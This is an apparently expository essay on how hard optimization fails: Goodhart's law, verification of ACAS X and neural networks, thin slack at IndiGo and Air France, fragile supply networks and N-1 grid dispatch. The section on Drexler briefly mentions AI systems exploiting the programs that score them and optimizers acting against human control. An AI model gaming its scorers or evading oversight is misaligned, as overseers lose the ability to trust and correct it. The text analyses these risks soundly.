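Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The amount of harm depends on the kind of error in the measure. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the measure as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ is the error. They represent harder optimization by looking only at outcomes with $M > m$ and letting $m$ grow without limit.

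Sometimes the measure stays informative about the goal throughout, and there is no Goodhart effect. In the benign form of the effect, the correlation between measure and goal disappears among the highest scores, but the goal still rises to its maximum. In the weak form, the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and in the strong form, the goal falls to its minimum.

If the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, the effect is benign. With variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, the average true value among the highest scores is

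$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\, m$$

For example, if the goal and the discrepancy are uncorrelated and the goal has four times the variance, about four fifths of a very high score comes from the goal. The score barely helps to tell which of the top few plans is better, so the last bit of optimization achieves little, but it does no harm on average.

The strong form appears when enormous errors are rare but not negligible (a heavy tail) and tend to occur where the true value is low. A very high score is then much more likely to come from a huge error than from an excellent plan. In one version of the example that Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse, outcomes picked without regard to score have an average true value of 1, while those that score above 20 average about 1/400. But they also found that a lighter tail makes the true value collapse faster in this example, so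 the relation between error and true value matters as well as the thickness of the tail.

The tail of the error distribution also determines how large a safety margin must be. The MOSEK chapter by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski shows that if errors are normally distributed, a margin of 5.13 standard deviations keeps the chance of breaking a constraint below one in a million. If the planner knows only the standard deviation, the best guarantee they offer is Chebyshev's inequality, which requires a margin of 1,000 standard deviations for the same assurance.

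Most errors in a paint plant or a warehouse probably have limits. A 20-minute mixer wash will not take a year. An exact solver also stops at the best score its model allows, so $m$ cannot grow forever. Both limits make the strong form less likely in narrow domains, though errors that spread from one part of a system to another could be an exception. The evidence is thin either way, and Majka and El-Mhamdi list measuring these tails in real applications as future work.

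### Can hard optimization limit itself?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that strong optimization can make a system safer. A race car cannot carry passengers because the extra seats would slow it down, and Drexler expects optimization for a task to similarly remove abilities that the task does not need. This requires objectives that are limited in space, time and scope, and that penalize both resource use and effects outside the task. The system then gets no reward for distant effects, and planning for them uses up resources. Drexler therefore expects well-optimized components to spend no time on plans for world domination.

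This is a fairly convincing argument about narrow programs acting against human control. A penalty on resource use discourages any scheme that needs extra computing or materials, even one nobody foresaw. But the same penalty can increase the risk of ordinary operational failure. A spare crew or an idle hour also uses resources, and unless the model gives it some value, harder optimization will remove it.

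The penalty for effects outside the task has a different limitation, because it works only for effects that somebody has assigned a penalty to. Drexler suggests training AI models to predict what people would approve of and using them to flag the effects that were left out. That could help, but these models would have errors of their own, and AI systems have already learned to exploit the programs that score them.

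Dalrymple and colleagues deal with pressure more directly by requiring that a system be able to satisfy its safety specification completely. If the paint plant's manager treats profit the same way and settles for £2,800 a day, the target does not by itself favour the plans that work, but the manager is free to choose on other grounds.

One such ground is spare mixer time. Of the plans that reach the target, four batches of white and two of red leaves the most spare time, enough for the forgotten wash. The cautious modeller reached the same plan by setting time aside for washing. This manager doesn't need to know about the wash, because it uses mixer time, which was already in the model.

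Suppose instead that red pigment gives off harmful fumes and the model has no variable for air quality. Leaving spare minutes on the mixer would not protect anyone from the fumes, a penalty for side effects would not count them, and a plan could meet the whole specification while making the air unsafe to breathe. The manager could still require new plans to stay close to ones that staff have already worked with safely, even without knowing why those were safe. But this would rule out any better plans the solver might have found that differ more from the old ones, and it relies on staff noticing if the old plans made them ill.

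## How the size of the state space limits what can be checked

The paint plant's manager could deal with the fumes by adding air quality to the model, but each new variable multiplies the number of situations in which the model has to be right. That number, the size of the state space, limits what anyone can check. It is different from the number of plans a solver searches, which can be astronomical without doing any harm.

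### Twenty stops and 441 numbers

Suppose a van leaves a depot, visits 20 customers and returns. It can visit them in

$$20! = 20 \times 19 \times \dots \times 1 \approx 2.4 \times 10^{18}$$

different orders. Listing them all at a billion a second would take 77 years, but an exact solver doesn't need to. The best way to finish a route depends on where the van is and which customers remain, and the order of the earlier stops makes no difference. The program therefore only has to store the best partial route for each set of visited customers and each last stop. There are about 10.5 million of these, which an ordinary laptop can handle in seconds.

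The model behind all these routes is small. It contains 420 travel times (one in each direction between each pair of the 21 locations), 20 handover times and the length of the driver's shift. It also relies on the parcels fitting in the van, the addresses being right, the roads being open, and a journey taking as long at 9 a.m. as at noon. Staff can measure or check all of this.

If one travel time between two customers is wrong, the error affects every route that uses that leg, which is one route in 20, or about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ routes. Correcting that one number fixes all of them. A larger search makes the solver more likely to find a route that scores well because a travel time is underestimated, but the remedy is still to measure the 441 travel times accurately.

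The model represents a single situation if travel times never vary, but $2^{420}$ situations, or about $2.7 \times 10^{126}$, if each of the 420 legs can be either clear or congested. A dispatcher who wants a route that always finishes on time has to account for all of them.

### Exhaustive checking, sound abstraction and sampling

Exhaustive checking tests every situation the model can represent. If the plan passes every test, it is safe throughout the model, which is the strongest guarantee any check can provide. But the number of situations multiplies with each added variable, and no computer could test all $2^{420}$ combinations of 420 binary variables.

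Sound abstraction replaces the model with a coarser one that includes every behaviour of the original. If nothing goes wrong in the coarse model, nothing can go wrong in the original. For the van, the dispatcher can assume that every leg is congested. A route that fits into the shift under that assumption fits in every other case too, because clearing a road only makes the van earlier. Adding up 21 travel times and 20 handover times is therefore enough to check all $2^{420}$ cases.

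The drawback is false alarms. A route may fail this check only because the check includes the case where all 21 of its legs are congested at once, which might never happen. Someone then has to refine the abstraction or give up a route that would have worked. The proof also does not cover a closed bridge, which is neither clear nor congested.

Another way to check a system is to test it on randomly sampled situations. By the rule of three, if three million such tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the system fails in fewer than one situation in a million. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the state space, so sampling remains feasible when the other methods do not. But one millionth of a huge state space is still many situations, and the bound applies only to situations drawn from the distribution the tester used. If the tester treats congestion on each leg as independent,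 the sample will contain almost no days on which snow slows the whole city.

### ACAS X, an optimized table for avoiding collisions

In contrast to the delivery problem, an aircraft collision-avoidance system has very few options to choose from but must choose correctly in a vast number of situations. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X to succeed TCAS II, the system that large passenger aircraft must carry. Both can tell a pilot to climb, descend or limit a climb or descent. The designers of TCAS II wrote rules based on the geometry of flight paths, while the designers of ACAS X used a computer to optimize the advice.

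Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe the method. The designers estimated how likely each aircraft is to climb, descend or turn, with and without an advisory. They put these probabilities into a Markov decision process, a model in which each action in each situation leads to various next situations with known probabilities. In the standard form of such a model, the score of action $a$ in situation $s$ is

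$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $c$ is the immediate cost and $P$ is the probability of moving to situation $s'$. The score is the immediate cost plus the expected later cost, assuming the best choices from then on. In ACAS X, the highest cost is for a near collision, which means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of another aircraft. Disturbing the pilot has a lower cost. The computer solves the model in advance and stores the scores in a table. In flight, the system looks up the situation and picks the best of 16 advisories or "clear of conflict", which requires no action from the pilot.

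Jeannin and colleagues worked with the development team to check this table. For each advisory, they first worked out a safe region, the set of positions and speeds from which following the advisory avoids a near collision. For example, an aircraft in level flight might have traffic ahead at the same height and be advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. A pilot who responds immediately, with an acceleration of a quarter of gravity, reaches that rate after 3.1 seconds and has gained 39 feet. Gaining 100 feet takes a total of about five and a half seconds. The advisory is safe if the other aircraft needs longer than that to come within 500 feet horizontally.

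A pilot who climbs harder than the advisory requires will be higher, so one formula covers every way of obeying it. This abstraction is sound, and Jeannin and colleagues used a theorem prover to confirm that no near collision can follow from a safe region. The proof assumes that the sensors are perfect, the pilot responds within a set delay, neither aircraft turns, and the other aircraft holds its speed and rate of climb or descent. The proof does not depend on the table, so the regions remain valid when the designers change it.

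The next step was exhaustive. The table's grid has 187 angles and 37 speeds of relative motion, 101 horizontal distances, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 45 height differences and 33 states of the current advisory:

$$187 \times 37 \times 101 \times 25 \times 25 \times 45 \times 33 = 648{,}591{,}384{,}375$$

The safe regions allowed each point to be checked with simple arithmetic, without simulating possible futures. At a million points a second, checking the whole table would take about a week. Jeannin and colleagues considered only one other aircraft. Tracking a second on the same grid would multiply the number of points by 786 million, and the same check would take about 16 million years.

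### What the check found, and what it left out

For a pilot who takes three seconds to react, the table's advice could not be proved safe at 15.2 billion points, or 2.3% of the total, where a different advisory could have been. For a pilot who reacts immediately, the figure was 2.4%. The remaining 97.7% or so include points where no advisory could be proved safe, such as when two aircraft are already too close to manoeuvre.

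The 15.2 billion points also do not measure how often ACAS X would fail. The grid they belong to is finest where the danger may be greatest, and real encounters are not spread evenly over it. At many of the points, the system would have corrected its advice a few seconds later, but the proof did not include later corrections. Some points may also reflect a deliberate trade-off, since the optimizer minimized average cost while the proof covered the worst case.

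At least one was a real defect. In that case, one aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and another, 1,200 feet above it and 4,000 feet away, is descending at the same rate. They would pass each other safely, but the table's advice is "do not climb". The first aircraft levels off, and about 20 seconds later the two nearly collide. The main cause was an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet. The optimizer had worked correctly on a model that contained this error, and the developers began improving the estimate. They also received counterexamples to use as simulation tests, and discussed having the system replace an unsafe advisory with a safe one in flight.

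Even 649 billion points did not cover the whole table. The system interpolates scores between grid points, and an advisory can score best in the middle of a cell without scoring best at any corner. The check also ignored scores that the system adds in flight to account for the ground or for coordination with other aircraft. Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) covered sequences of advisories. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer) treated the encounter as a game because earlier analyses had severely restricted how the other aircraft could fly.

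The January 2025 collision between an Army helicopter and an airliner near Reagan National Airport in Washington, which killed 67 people, shows why such omissions matter. The airliner's TCAS II warned of traffic but gave no instruction to climb or descend, because it suppresses these instructions below 900 feet during a descent. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) describes simulations by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. In these, ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, would have warned the crew about eight seconds earlier but would also have given no instruction, because it has the same cut-off. When the investigators allowed instructions down to 300 feet, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%. The table that Jeannin and colleagues checked does not include height above the ground, so even a table with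 no counterexamples would have made no difference.

It is unclear how widely airlines use ACAS Xa. In the FAA presentation *Collision Avoidance Systems*, Maggard (2023) said that nobody had yet applied for certification under the 2020 standard. The European Union has accepted the system as an alternative to TCAS II since March 2025, according to FlightGlobal. In *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, Bianco writes that it has flown on commercial aircraft for years, which is hard to reconcile with the FAA's account. In February 2026, the NTSB (2026) urged the FAA to require ACAS X on new aircraft and to have existing ones retrofitted. The recommendations were still open in July.

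### Neural networks in place of the table

The tables take up several gigabytes, so researchers proposed compressing them into small neural networks, as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) recounts. The best-known are the 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft. Each has 300 hidden neurons. *MUC-G4* (2025) lists their five possible outputs: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

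A network accepts any combination of distances, angles and speeds, so its inputs cannot be checked one by one. Each of its 300 neurons can be on or off, which gives up to $2^{300}$ combinations. Verification programs use sound abstraction, which takes a whole range of inputs and computes bounds that are certain to contain every possible output for that range.

For example, suppose one neuron outputs $x$ when $x$ is positive and zero otherwise, another does the same for $-x$, and the network adds the two. For $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, each neuron outputs at most 1. Adding these maximums gives a bound of 2, which is too loose to prove that the output stays below 1.5. The checker can also use branch and bound, splitting the range at zero. In each half, one neuron outputs zero, so the bound falls to 1 and the proof succeeds.

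Researchers have compared such programs in an annual competition since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 programs. The ACAS Xu benchmark contains 186 questions about the 45 networks and allows 116 seconds for each question. Other benchmarks use much larger networks that recognize images. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, computes its bounds on graphics processors and splits ranges much as in the example. Ladner and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem.

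The verified properties are also much narrower than "the aircraft will not collide." A typical one for ACAS Xu, described in Genin, Papusha and colleagues' *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, is that the network gives no alert if the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Avoiding a collision takes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next, and errors can accumulate. Researchers have proved collision avoidance over whole encounters for two simpler open-source systems, HCAS and VCAS. Finding out how often a property fails is also harder than finding out whether it ever does. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026), a branch-and-bound method ran out of time on every ACAS Xu test of this kind, though two other methods bounded the probability.

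There can be a model gap even between a network and its own proof, because many verification programs reason about exact numbers while the network runs on a computer that rounds. Ladner and colleagues tightened the competition's rules in 2026 because a small tolerance for rounding could make two contradictory answers both count as correct. They acknowledge that the new rules don't settle cases very close to the boundary.

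*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes a hybrid that avoids some of these difficulties. The hybrid stores table entries for certain ranges of inputs and uses the network only outside them. This can guarantee that the system agrees with the table where it matters, but the system will also reproduce any bad advice in those entries.

### When a large search is tolerable

The number of possible plans is a poor reason to worry about a solver. The delivery van's $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ routes are tolerable because the routing model is small, staff can measure the numbers in it, and a worst-case check can cover every situation it represents. ACAS X chooses from only 17 options but is much harder to verify. Its timing estimate was wrong, and the check left out turns, the ground and any third aircraft.

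Adding variables to a model does not always help. A company that adds weather and traffic to its routing model accounts for two conditions it had left out, but the state space may become so large that the company can check only a sample of it. It might do better to keep the smaller model and assume slow roads throughout, even if that means a few fewer deliveries a day.

All of this concerns ordinary operational failure. A small state space gives more direct reassurance that an optimizer will not act against human control. The ACAS X table has no variables for the engineers who maintain it or the switch that turns it off, so none of its entries can depend on them. Nobody can list all the things that the output of a general AI model might depend on when it reads and writes ordinary language.

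## Schedules and supply chains without slack

A dispatcher who checks a route against the worst case will have time to spare on most days. A plan that minimizes cost usually has little slack, because the solver removes any slack that adds cost but has no value in its model.

Suppose the paint plant receives pigment once a week and could keep an extra week's supply for £20 a week. If every delivery arrives in the model, the extra stock has no value and the solver orders none. But suppose the supplier actually misses one delivery in 200, and each miss stops the plant for a week. At £3,000 a day for five days, a miss costs £15,000, or £75 a week on average. The extra stock is worth its cost if more than one delivery in 750 fails.

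Airline schedules lose slack time in the same way. *Managing delay in tail assignment* (Baty and Parmentier, 2026) studies how Air France decides which aircraft flies which flights. Some aircraft burn less fuel than others, even of the same type, so the cheapest plan flies the more efficient ones as much as possible, leaving them little time on the ground between flights.

### How one late aircraft delays others

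After landing, an aircraft needs a certain time for unloading, refuelling and boarding before it can leave again. Any scheduled time beyond this is slack. If an aircraft lands $D$ minutes late, it starts its next flight late by

$$D_{\text{next}} = \max(0,\; D - \text{slack})$$

plus any new delay that arises on the way. Suppose an aircraft has six flights in a day and the first runs 45 minutes late. With no slack, all six are 45 minutes late, which makes 270 minutes in total. With 10 minutes of slack at each turn, the delays are 45, 35, 25, 15, 5 and 0 minutes, a total of 125.

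The five turns include 50 minutes of slack, which saves 145 minutes of delay in this case and nothing on a punctual day. If a minute on the ground cost the airline as much as a minute of delay, the slack would pay for itself only if a delay like this happened on more than about one day in three. A minute of delay probably costs more, since it affects a whole planeload of passengers, but cutting slack is not necessarily a mistake.

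Planned slack can also be misleading. Baty and Parmentier note that Air France calculates its "minimum" turn times more like medians. If so, about half of all turns would take longer than the model allows, even on an ordinary day.

Shared crews make delays spread further. In *Data-driven modeling of systemic delay propagation under severe meteorological conditions* (2013), a simulation of airline delays, a flight cannot leave until all its connections have arrived. One late arrival can therefore hold up several departures. Suppose the crew and the aircraft go on to different flights at every stop, so that each late flight delays two more. With 10 minutes of slack everywhere, the original 45-minute delay now reaches 31 flights:

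$$45 + 2 \times 35 + 4 \times 25 + 8 \times 15 + 16 \times 5 = 415 \text{ minutes}$$

With 20 minutes of slack, the delay reaches only seven flights and totals 115 minutes. Doubling the slack cuts the total delay by nearly three quarters here, compared with 40% when the crew stays with the aircraft. Real networks are less extreme, because crews often do stay with their aircraft and two late arrivals may hold up the same departure. But a planner who looks at one aircraft at a time will underestimate how much delay slack prevents. Slack may also be needed at airports other than those where delays start. *Integrating Delay-Absorption Capability into Flight Departure Delay Prediction* (2025) describes a classification in which some airports create little delay themselves but pass on a lot.

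The formula leaves out the worst outcome, in which a delay takes a crew past its limit on working hours. The flight then has to wait for another crew, or the airline cancels it. The aircraft and its next crew may then be in different cities the following morning.

### IndiGo in December 2025

IndiGo operates roughly two-thirds of India's domestic flights, and in late 2025 ran about 2,300 flights a day. In January 2024 the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), India's aviation regulator, announced stricter duty rules to reduce pilot fatigue. The rules raised weekly rest from 36 to 48 hours and cut permitted night landings from six to two, according to the German broadcaster DW. The first phase began on 1 July 2025 and the second on 1 November, according to the aviation minister's *Statement Regarding Operational Disruption in the services of Indigo* (Naidu, 2025).

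The new rules tightened the constraints on every roster. A pilot with two night landings could keep both, while a pilot with six had to give up four. Rosters that had used the full old allowance therefore needed the most rebuilding.

IndiGo cancelled 1,232 flights in November, 755 of them because of crew and duty-time problems, according to Financial Express' *DGCA summons* (2025). The Tribune's *DGCA slaps Rs 22-cr fine on IndiGo over December flight disruptions* (2026) reports that the airline cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852 from 3 to 5 December, stranding more than 300,000 passengers. IndiGo usually operates 2,300 flights a day, so it cancelled more than a third of its schedule over those three days. On 5 December it flew only 706 flights, and the government temporarily eased some of the new rules.

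A DGCA committee found that the main causes included "over-optimisation of operations", poor preparation for the new rules, inadequate software and weak management. *IndiGo flight disruptions* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the committee also found IndiGo had designed its rosters to maximize duty periods. The airline relied increasingly on extended duties, on swapping aircraft between flights and on flying crews as passengers to wherever it needed them next, and it left minimal margins for recovery. The regulator fined IndiGo 222 million rupees, and the airline's chief executive later left.

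The committee's full report is confidential, according to *DGCA committee submits report on IndiGo flight disruption in early December* (Patel, 2025), so outsiders cannot tell how close the rosters were to a solver's proven optimum. "Over-optimisation" seems to refer to using crews and aircraft as fully as possible, a policy that managers chose and that solvers are good at carrying out.

In a stock-exchange filing, *Clarification on news item appearing in moneycontrol.com dated December 04, 2025* (2025), InterGlobe Aviation, the company that runs IndiGo, blamed a combination of minor technology faults, the new winter schedule, bad weather, congestion and the new duty rules. It said nobody could feasibly have anticipated how these would compound. Small delays can compound when they hit the same flight. Ten minutes of slack absorbs three separate 8-minute delays on different days, but if all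 three hit one flight, 14 minutes of delay carry over to the next.

However, other Indian airlines flew under the same rules and reported no similar problems (Connor, *IndiGo cancellations snarl India's air travel for fourth day*, 2025). IndiGo admitted to the DGCA that it had underestimated how many crew members it would need (News On AIR, *DGCA Reviews IndiGo After Major Flight Disruptions*, 2025). IndiGo later called the circumstances only "partially unforeseen" in a proposal summarized in the Competition Commission of India's *Notice Inviting Public Comments on the Commitment Application* (2026).

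### Enough pilots, but too few captains at night

A government review put the number of IndiGo's Airbus pilots in November at 4,575, 891 more than a benchmark of six crews per aircraft requires. *DGCA committee files report on IndiGo chaos* (Tripathi, 2025) reported this as a sign that scheduling was the more likely cause of the cancellations. According to *What caused IndiGo Crisis* (2025), the same review found that crews were flying only 55% of the 100 hours a month that the rules allow.

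According to the airline's own figures in AFM's *Major Indian Carrier Requests FDTL Flexibility to Manage Pilot Availability* (2025), it needed 2,422 captains and had 2,357, and it needed 2,153 first officers and had 2,194. The two requirements add up to exactly 4,575, so the review may have mistaken the number of pilots IndiGo needed for the number it had. The mistake would matter little, because the 4,551 pilots available were still well above the benchmark.

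Both sets of figures can be right, because they concern different constraints. On average, IndiGo's pilots flew well below the monthly limit on hours, but the new limits on rest and night landings probably were binding for many of them. The DGCA found that the gap between required and available crew was especially clear at night. IndiGo's slack elsewhere did not make up for the shortage, because a spare first officer cannot take a captain's place, and a pilot with unused daytime hours still cannot make a third night landing.

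IndiGo was short of 65 captains, or 2.7% of the number it needed, yet it cancelled more than a third of its flights over three days. Delays spreading through shared crews and aircraft could account for much of this difference, but some of the cancellations were deliberate. Outlook India's *IndiGo Tells DGCA Cancellations Were Caused By ‘Compounding Effect’* reports that IndiGo told the DGCA it had made the large-scale cancellations on 5 December to stabilize operations and reposition aircraft and staff.

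The shortage came from poor preparation. *IndiGo scaled up ops but pilot count dipped* (Tripathi, 2025) reports that IndiGo told the DGCA in December 2024 that the proposed rules would require about 3% more crew. IndiGo needed 11% more captains in November 2025 than in October, though the larger winter schedule may explain some of the increase. Had the rise been only 3%, it would have had about 105 captains to spare. IndiGo let its total number of pilots fall from 5,463 in March to 5,085 in December instead of hiring more. Meanwhile, its approved winter schedule was 6.1% larger than its summer one, according to Zee Business' *IndiGo Crisis*.

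An exact solver could have helped by proving, from the new rules, the winter flights and an accurate count of captains, that no roster covered every flight. IndiGo had known about the rules for almost two years. Poor preparation probably explains why the airline ran short of captains, and thin buffers help explain why such a small shortage did so much damage. This was an ordinary operational failure, and managers cancelled flights and reorganized the network without interference from any program.

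Southwest Airlines had a comparable collapse in December 2022, when it cancelled about 16,900 flights after a winter storm and stranded more than two million passengers. No new duty rule was involved, and other US airlines recovered from the storm within days. Southwest's software for reassigning crews could not keep up with the cancellations, so staff matched crews to flights by hand. Like IndiGo, the airline eventually cancelled flights on purpose to get its aircraft and crews back into place. A faster optimizer would probably have helped Southwest, because quick replanning partly substitutes for slack.

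### Firebreaks in the wrong place

Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* gives a more general account of how optimized systems become fragile. It uses a simple model of a forest, a 32-by-32 grid whose squares each hold a tree or nothing. A spark lands on a square and burns any tree there, along with every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of squares that still hold a tree afterwards.

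If trees are planted at random, the yield rises with density up to a point and then falls, because most of the trees join into a single cluster that one spark can destroy. Carlson and Doyle instead added trees one at a time, each where it would increase the expected yield most, and got yields above 0.9. The resulting forest is dense, with empty squares forming firebreaks around compact groups of trees. The firebreaks are closer together where sparks are more likely.

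A smaller example shows the drawback. Suppose a forest has 100 trees in the north and 100 in the south, 90% of sparks land in the north, and there are enough firebreaks to divide the forest into 12 patches. A spark burns one whole patch. The best plan has nine patches in the north and three in the south, and on average a spark burns

$$0.9 \times \frac{100}{9} + 0.1 \times \frac{100}{3} \approx 13.3 \text{ trees}$$

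An even split, with six patches on each side, loses 16.7 trees per spark. The optimized forest loses 20% fewer as long as the forecast is right. But if the climate changes and 90% of sparks land in the south, the optimized forest loses 31.1 trees per spark, 87% more than the even one, which still loses 16.7.

Carlson and Doyle call this combination highly optimized tolerance. A system tuned to the shocks its designers expected handles them very well, but it is extremely sensitive to other shocks and to flaws in its own design. For example, a single tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through. In their model, fire sizes also follow a power law, a distribution with a heavy tail, even though the sparks do not. An optimized system may therefore turn small causes into large losses, so the severe form of Goodhart's law cannot be dismissed for narrow domains just because individual errors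 there are small. The losses are still limited, because a fire cannot burn more than the whole forest.

The model does not support leaving systems unoptimized, because at the same density, fires in a random forest are much larger on average than in the optimized one. Carlson and Doyle suggest accepting less than the peak yield by planting fewer trees and leaving more squares empty. They also stress that the model does not realistically represent forestry or any other specific system. It shows that optimization can produce this kind of fragility, but an investigator would still need evidence that it did so in a particular airline or supply chain.

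### Supply networks that fail all at once

Firms can protect themselves against a failed supplier by having a second one. Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, show that a network of firms can still be fragile when every firm has backup suppliers. In their model, each firm needs several custom-made inputs and has several possible suppliers for each. Each supply relationship works with probability $x$. A firm can produce only if, for every input, it has a working relationship with at least one supplier that can itself produce.

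Suppose there are $n$ inputs and $m$ possible suppliers for each, and a share $\rho$ of firms at one stage can produce. It follows that the share at the next stage is

$$\rho_{\text{next}} = \left(1 - (1 - x\rho)^m\right)^n$$

The inner bracket is the chance that one relationship fails to deliver, and raising it to the power $m$ gives the chance that all $m$ fail. With two inputs and two possible suppliers for each, the formula gives these results:

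| Chance that a relationship works | Firms producing after 10 stages | Firms producing after very many stages |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 99% |
| 90% | 97% | 97% |
| 85% | 87% | 86% |
| 80% | 42% | 0% |

A fall in the probability from 95% to 90% hardly affects production, so a firm that looked only at that range might think its supply chain very safe. A further fall to 80% stops most production. In a very long chain, output drops suddenly from 79% to zero when the probability falls below about 84.4%, a drop that Elliott and colleagues call a precipice. The decline in a ten-stage chain is more gradual but still severe.

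Making a relationship more reliable costs money, so each firm weighs this cost against its own expected profit. Their main result is that, for a range of costs and profits, these choices leave the network at the precipice. Individual failures then cause little trouble, because there are so many firms and supply chains. But a small shock that weakens every relationship at once, such as a slight tightening of credit, can stop most of the production.

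Each firm may have the best plan for its own business and proof that the plan meets every constraint, but the danger comes from losses further down the chain that no firm's model includes. Someone planning the whole network for the general good would include those losses and would never choose to put the network in that position. In that respect the result favours optimizing more, over a larger model. But the planner would need data that firms seldom share, and an error in a model that large could affect everyone.

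The effects of the March 2011 earthquake in Japan spread through supply networks to places far from the damage, according to research by Carvalho and others that Elliott and colleagues cite. The disaster closed a Merck factory at Onahama, the only one in the world that made Xirallic, a pigment that gives some car paints their glitter. Ford and Chrysler restricted orders for cars in certain colours, including in the United States. This is good evidence of the danger of relying on a single source, but not of a precipice, because the disruption began with the loss of one factory rather than a slight weakening of every supply relationship. Elliott and colleagues mention Covid-19 as a closer match, because it made deliveries less certain across many suppliers at once.

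### Putting slack into the model

People who build optimizers can reasonably blame the model rather than the optimization in all these cases. If slack is valuable, the model should include its value, and the solver will then provide it. The paint plant could add its supplier's failure rate to the model, and the solver's plan would include the extra pigment.

The simplest way to do this is to require a minimum amount of slack. Baty and Parmentier describe how Air France adds a fixed buffer to its turn times. The problem remains easy to solve, but the buffers rule out some cheaper plans and often leave no plan that covers every flight. An airline cannot accept that, and planners may stop using the optimizer.

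Their alternative is to assign a cost to delays. The model includes a set of scenarios, each listing the delays that arise on individual flights. For every possible route, the program works out how these delays would spread and adds their average cost to the cost of operating the flights. Long delays cost more per minute than short ones. The solver then leaves slack wherever it saves more than it costs. On Air France problems with up to 600 flights, the method took a few hours to find plans that were on average within 0.28% of the optimum. These plans balanced cost and delay better than those based on minimum turn times.

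This is an improvement, but it also moves slack away from places where the scenarios contain no trouble. Suppose two aircraft land at 10:00 and 10:20, two flights leave at 10:50 and 11:10, and each aircraft needs at least 30 minutes on the ground. If the aircraft leave in the order they landed, each has 20 minutes of slack. If they leave in the opposite order, the total slack is still 40 minutes, but the first to land has all of it and the second has none.

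Now suppose that in the scenarios the first aircraft is sometimes 40 minutes late because of fog at its previous airport, while the second is always on time. The solver will choose the opposite order, which absorbs the whole delay. But if the second aircraft is 40 minutes late one day, its next flight leaves 40 minutes late instead of 20. As in the forest, the solver has put the protection where problems occur in the scenarios.

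Scenarios drawn from past delays would also not have included the new duty rules for IndiGo's crews. Someone could have added the rules, which the DGCA had announced in advance, but a scenario based on IndiGo's own forecast of 3% more crew would have been misleading. The Air France model tracks delays through aircraft, not crews, so it would have missed the kind of shortage that stopped IndiGo.

A planner can guard against unforeseen trouble by setting a small minimum buffer everywhere and using scenarios to decide where to add more. Spare crews who can work many different flights offer broader protection than extra minutes on one connection. Neither would help much against a shock that uses up all the slack at once. The planner also has to choose the size of the minimum buffer without knowing which disruptions it will have to absorb. Grid operators have formal rules for how much reserve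 to keep, but an airline has to make more of that decision itself.

Such a buffer is also easy to cut because it looks like waste in a good year. In January 2026, after the DGCA had reduced IndiGo's schedule by 10%, the airline reported 2,400 captains against a requirement of 2,280, a margin of about 5%, according to Free Press Journal's *IndiGo Now Has Enough Pilots To Meet New Duty Norms* (2026). But Business Today's *Inside IndiGo’s FY26 hiring gap* (2026) reports that over the whole financial year the airline added 18,000 flights and only 330 pilots. Free Press Journal's *IndiGo MD Rahul Bhatia Calls For Review Of Pilot Duty Rules* (2026) reports that IndiGo's managing director has since called for a review of the duty rules, arguing that they raise costs and make cockpit crews less productive. Pilots' groups oppose any weakening of the rules.

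## Power dispatch under the N-1 criterion

Airlines largely decide how much slack to keep, but grid operators must follow the N-1 criterion, which requires the power system to survive the loss of any single component, such as a line, a transformer or a generating unit. Operators look for the cheapest plan that meets this requirement.

### Economic dispatch

Once an operator has chosen which power stations will run, it has to decide how much each one should produce. This is economic dispatch. In its simplest form, the operator forecasts demand, ranks the stations by their cost per megawatt-hour (MWh), and uses them in that order until their output matches demand. As a linear program, this is

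$$\text{minimize } \sum_g c_g p_g \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_g p_g = D, \quad 0 \le p_g \le P_g$$

where $p_g$ is the output of station $g$, $c_g$ is its cost per MWh, $P_g$ is its maximum output and $D$ is the demand.

The power also has to reach the customers. Electricity spreads over every available path, so operators cannot send it down a chosen line. The stations' outputs instead determine the flow $f_l$ on each line $l$, and the model needs a constraint that keeps each flow within the line's limit.

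Suppose a city needs 180 MW. A remote station can supply it for $20 per MWh over two identical lines, each limited to 100 MW. A local station charges $50 per MWh. The cheapest plan takes all the power from the remote station. Each line carries 90 MW, which is within its limit, and the city pays $3,600 an hour.

If one line fails, its 90 MW immediately moves to the other, which then carries 180 MW. The second line overheats or its protective relay disconnects it, and the city loses power.

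### Planning for the loss of a line

The N-1 criterion adds a constraint for every possible outage $k$ and every other line $l$:

$$|f_l + \text{LODF}(l,k)\, f_k| \le E_l$$

The line outage distribution factor (LODF) is the share of line $k$'s flow that shifts to line $l$ when $k$ fails, and $E_l$ is the emergency limit of line $l$. Outages of power stations and transformers lead to similar constraints.

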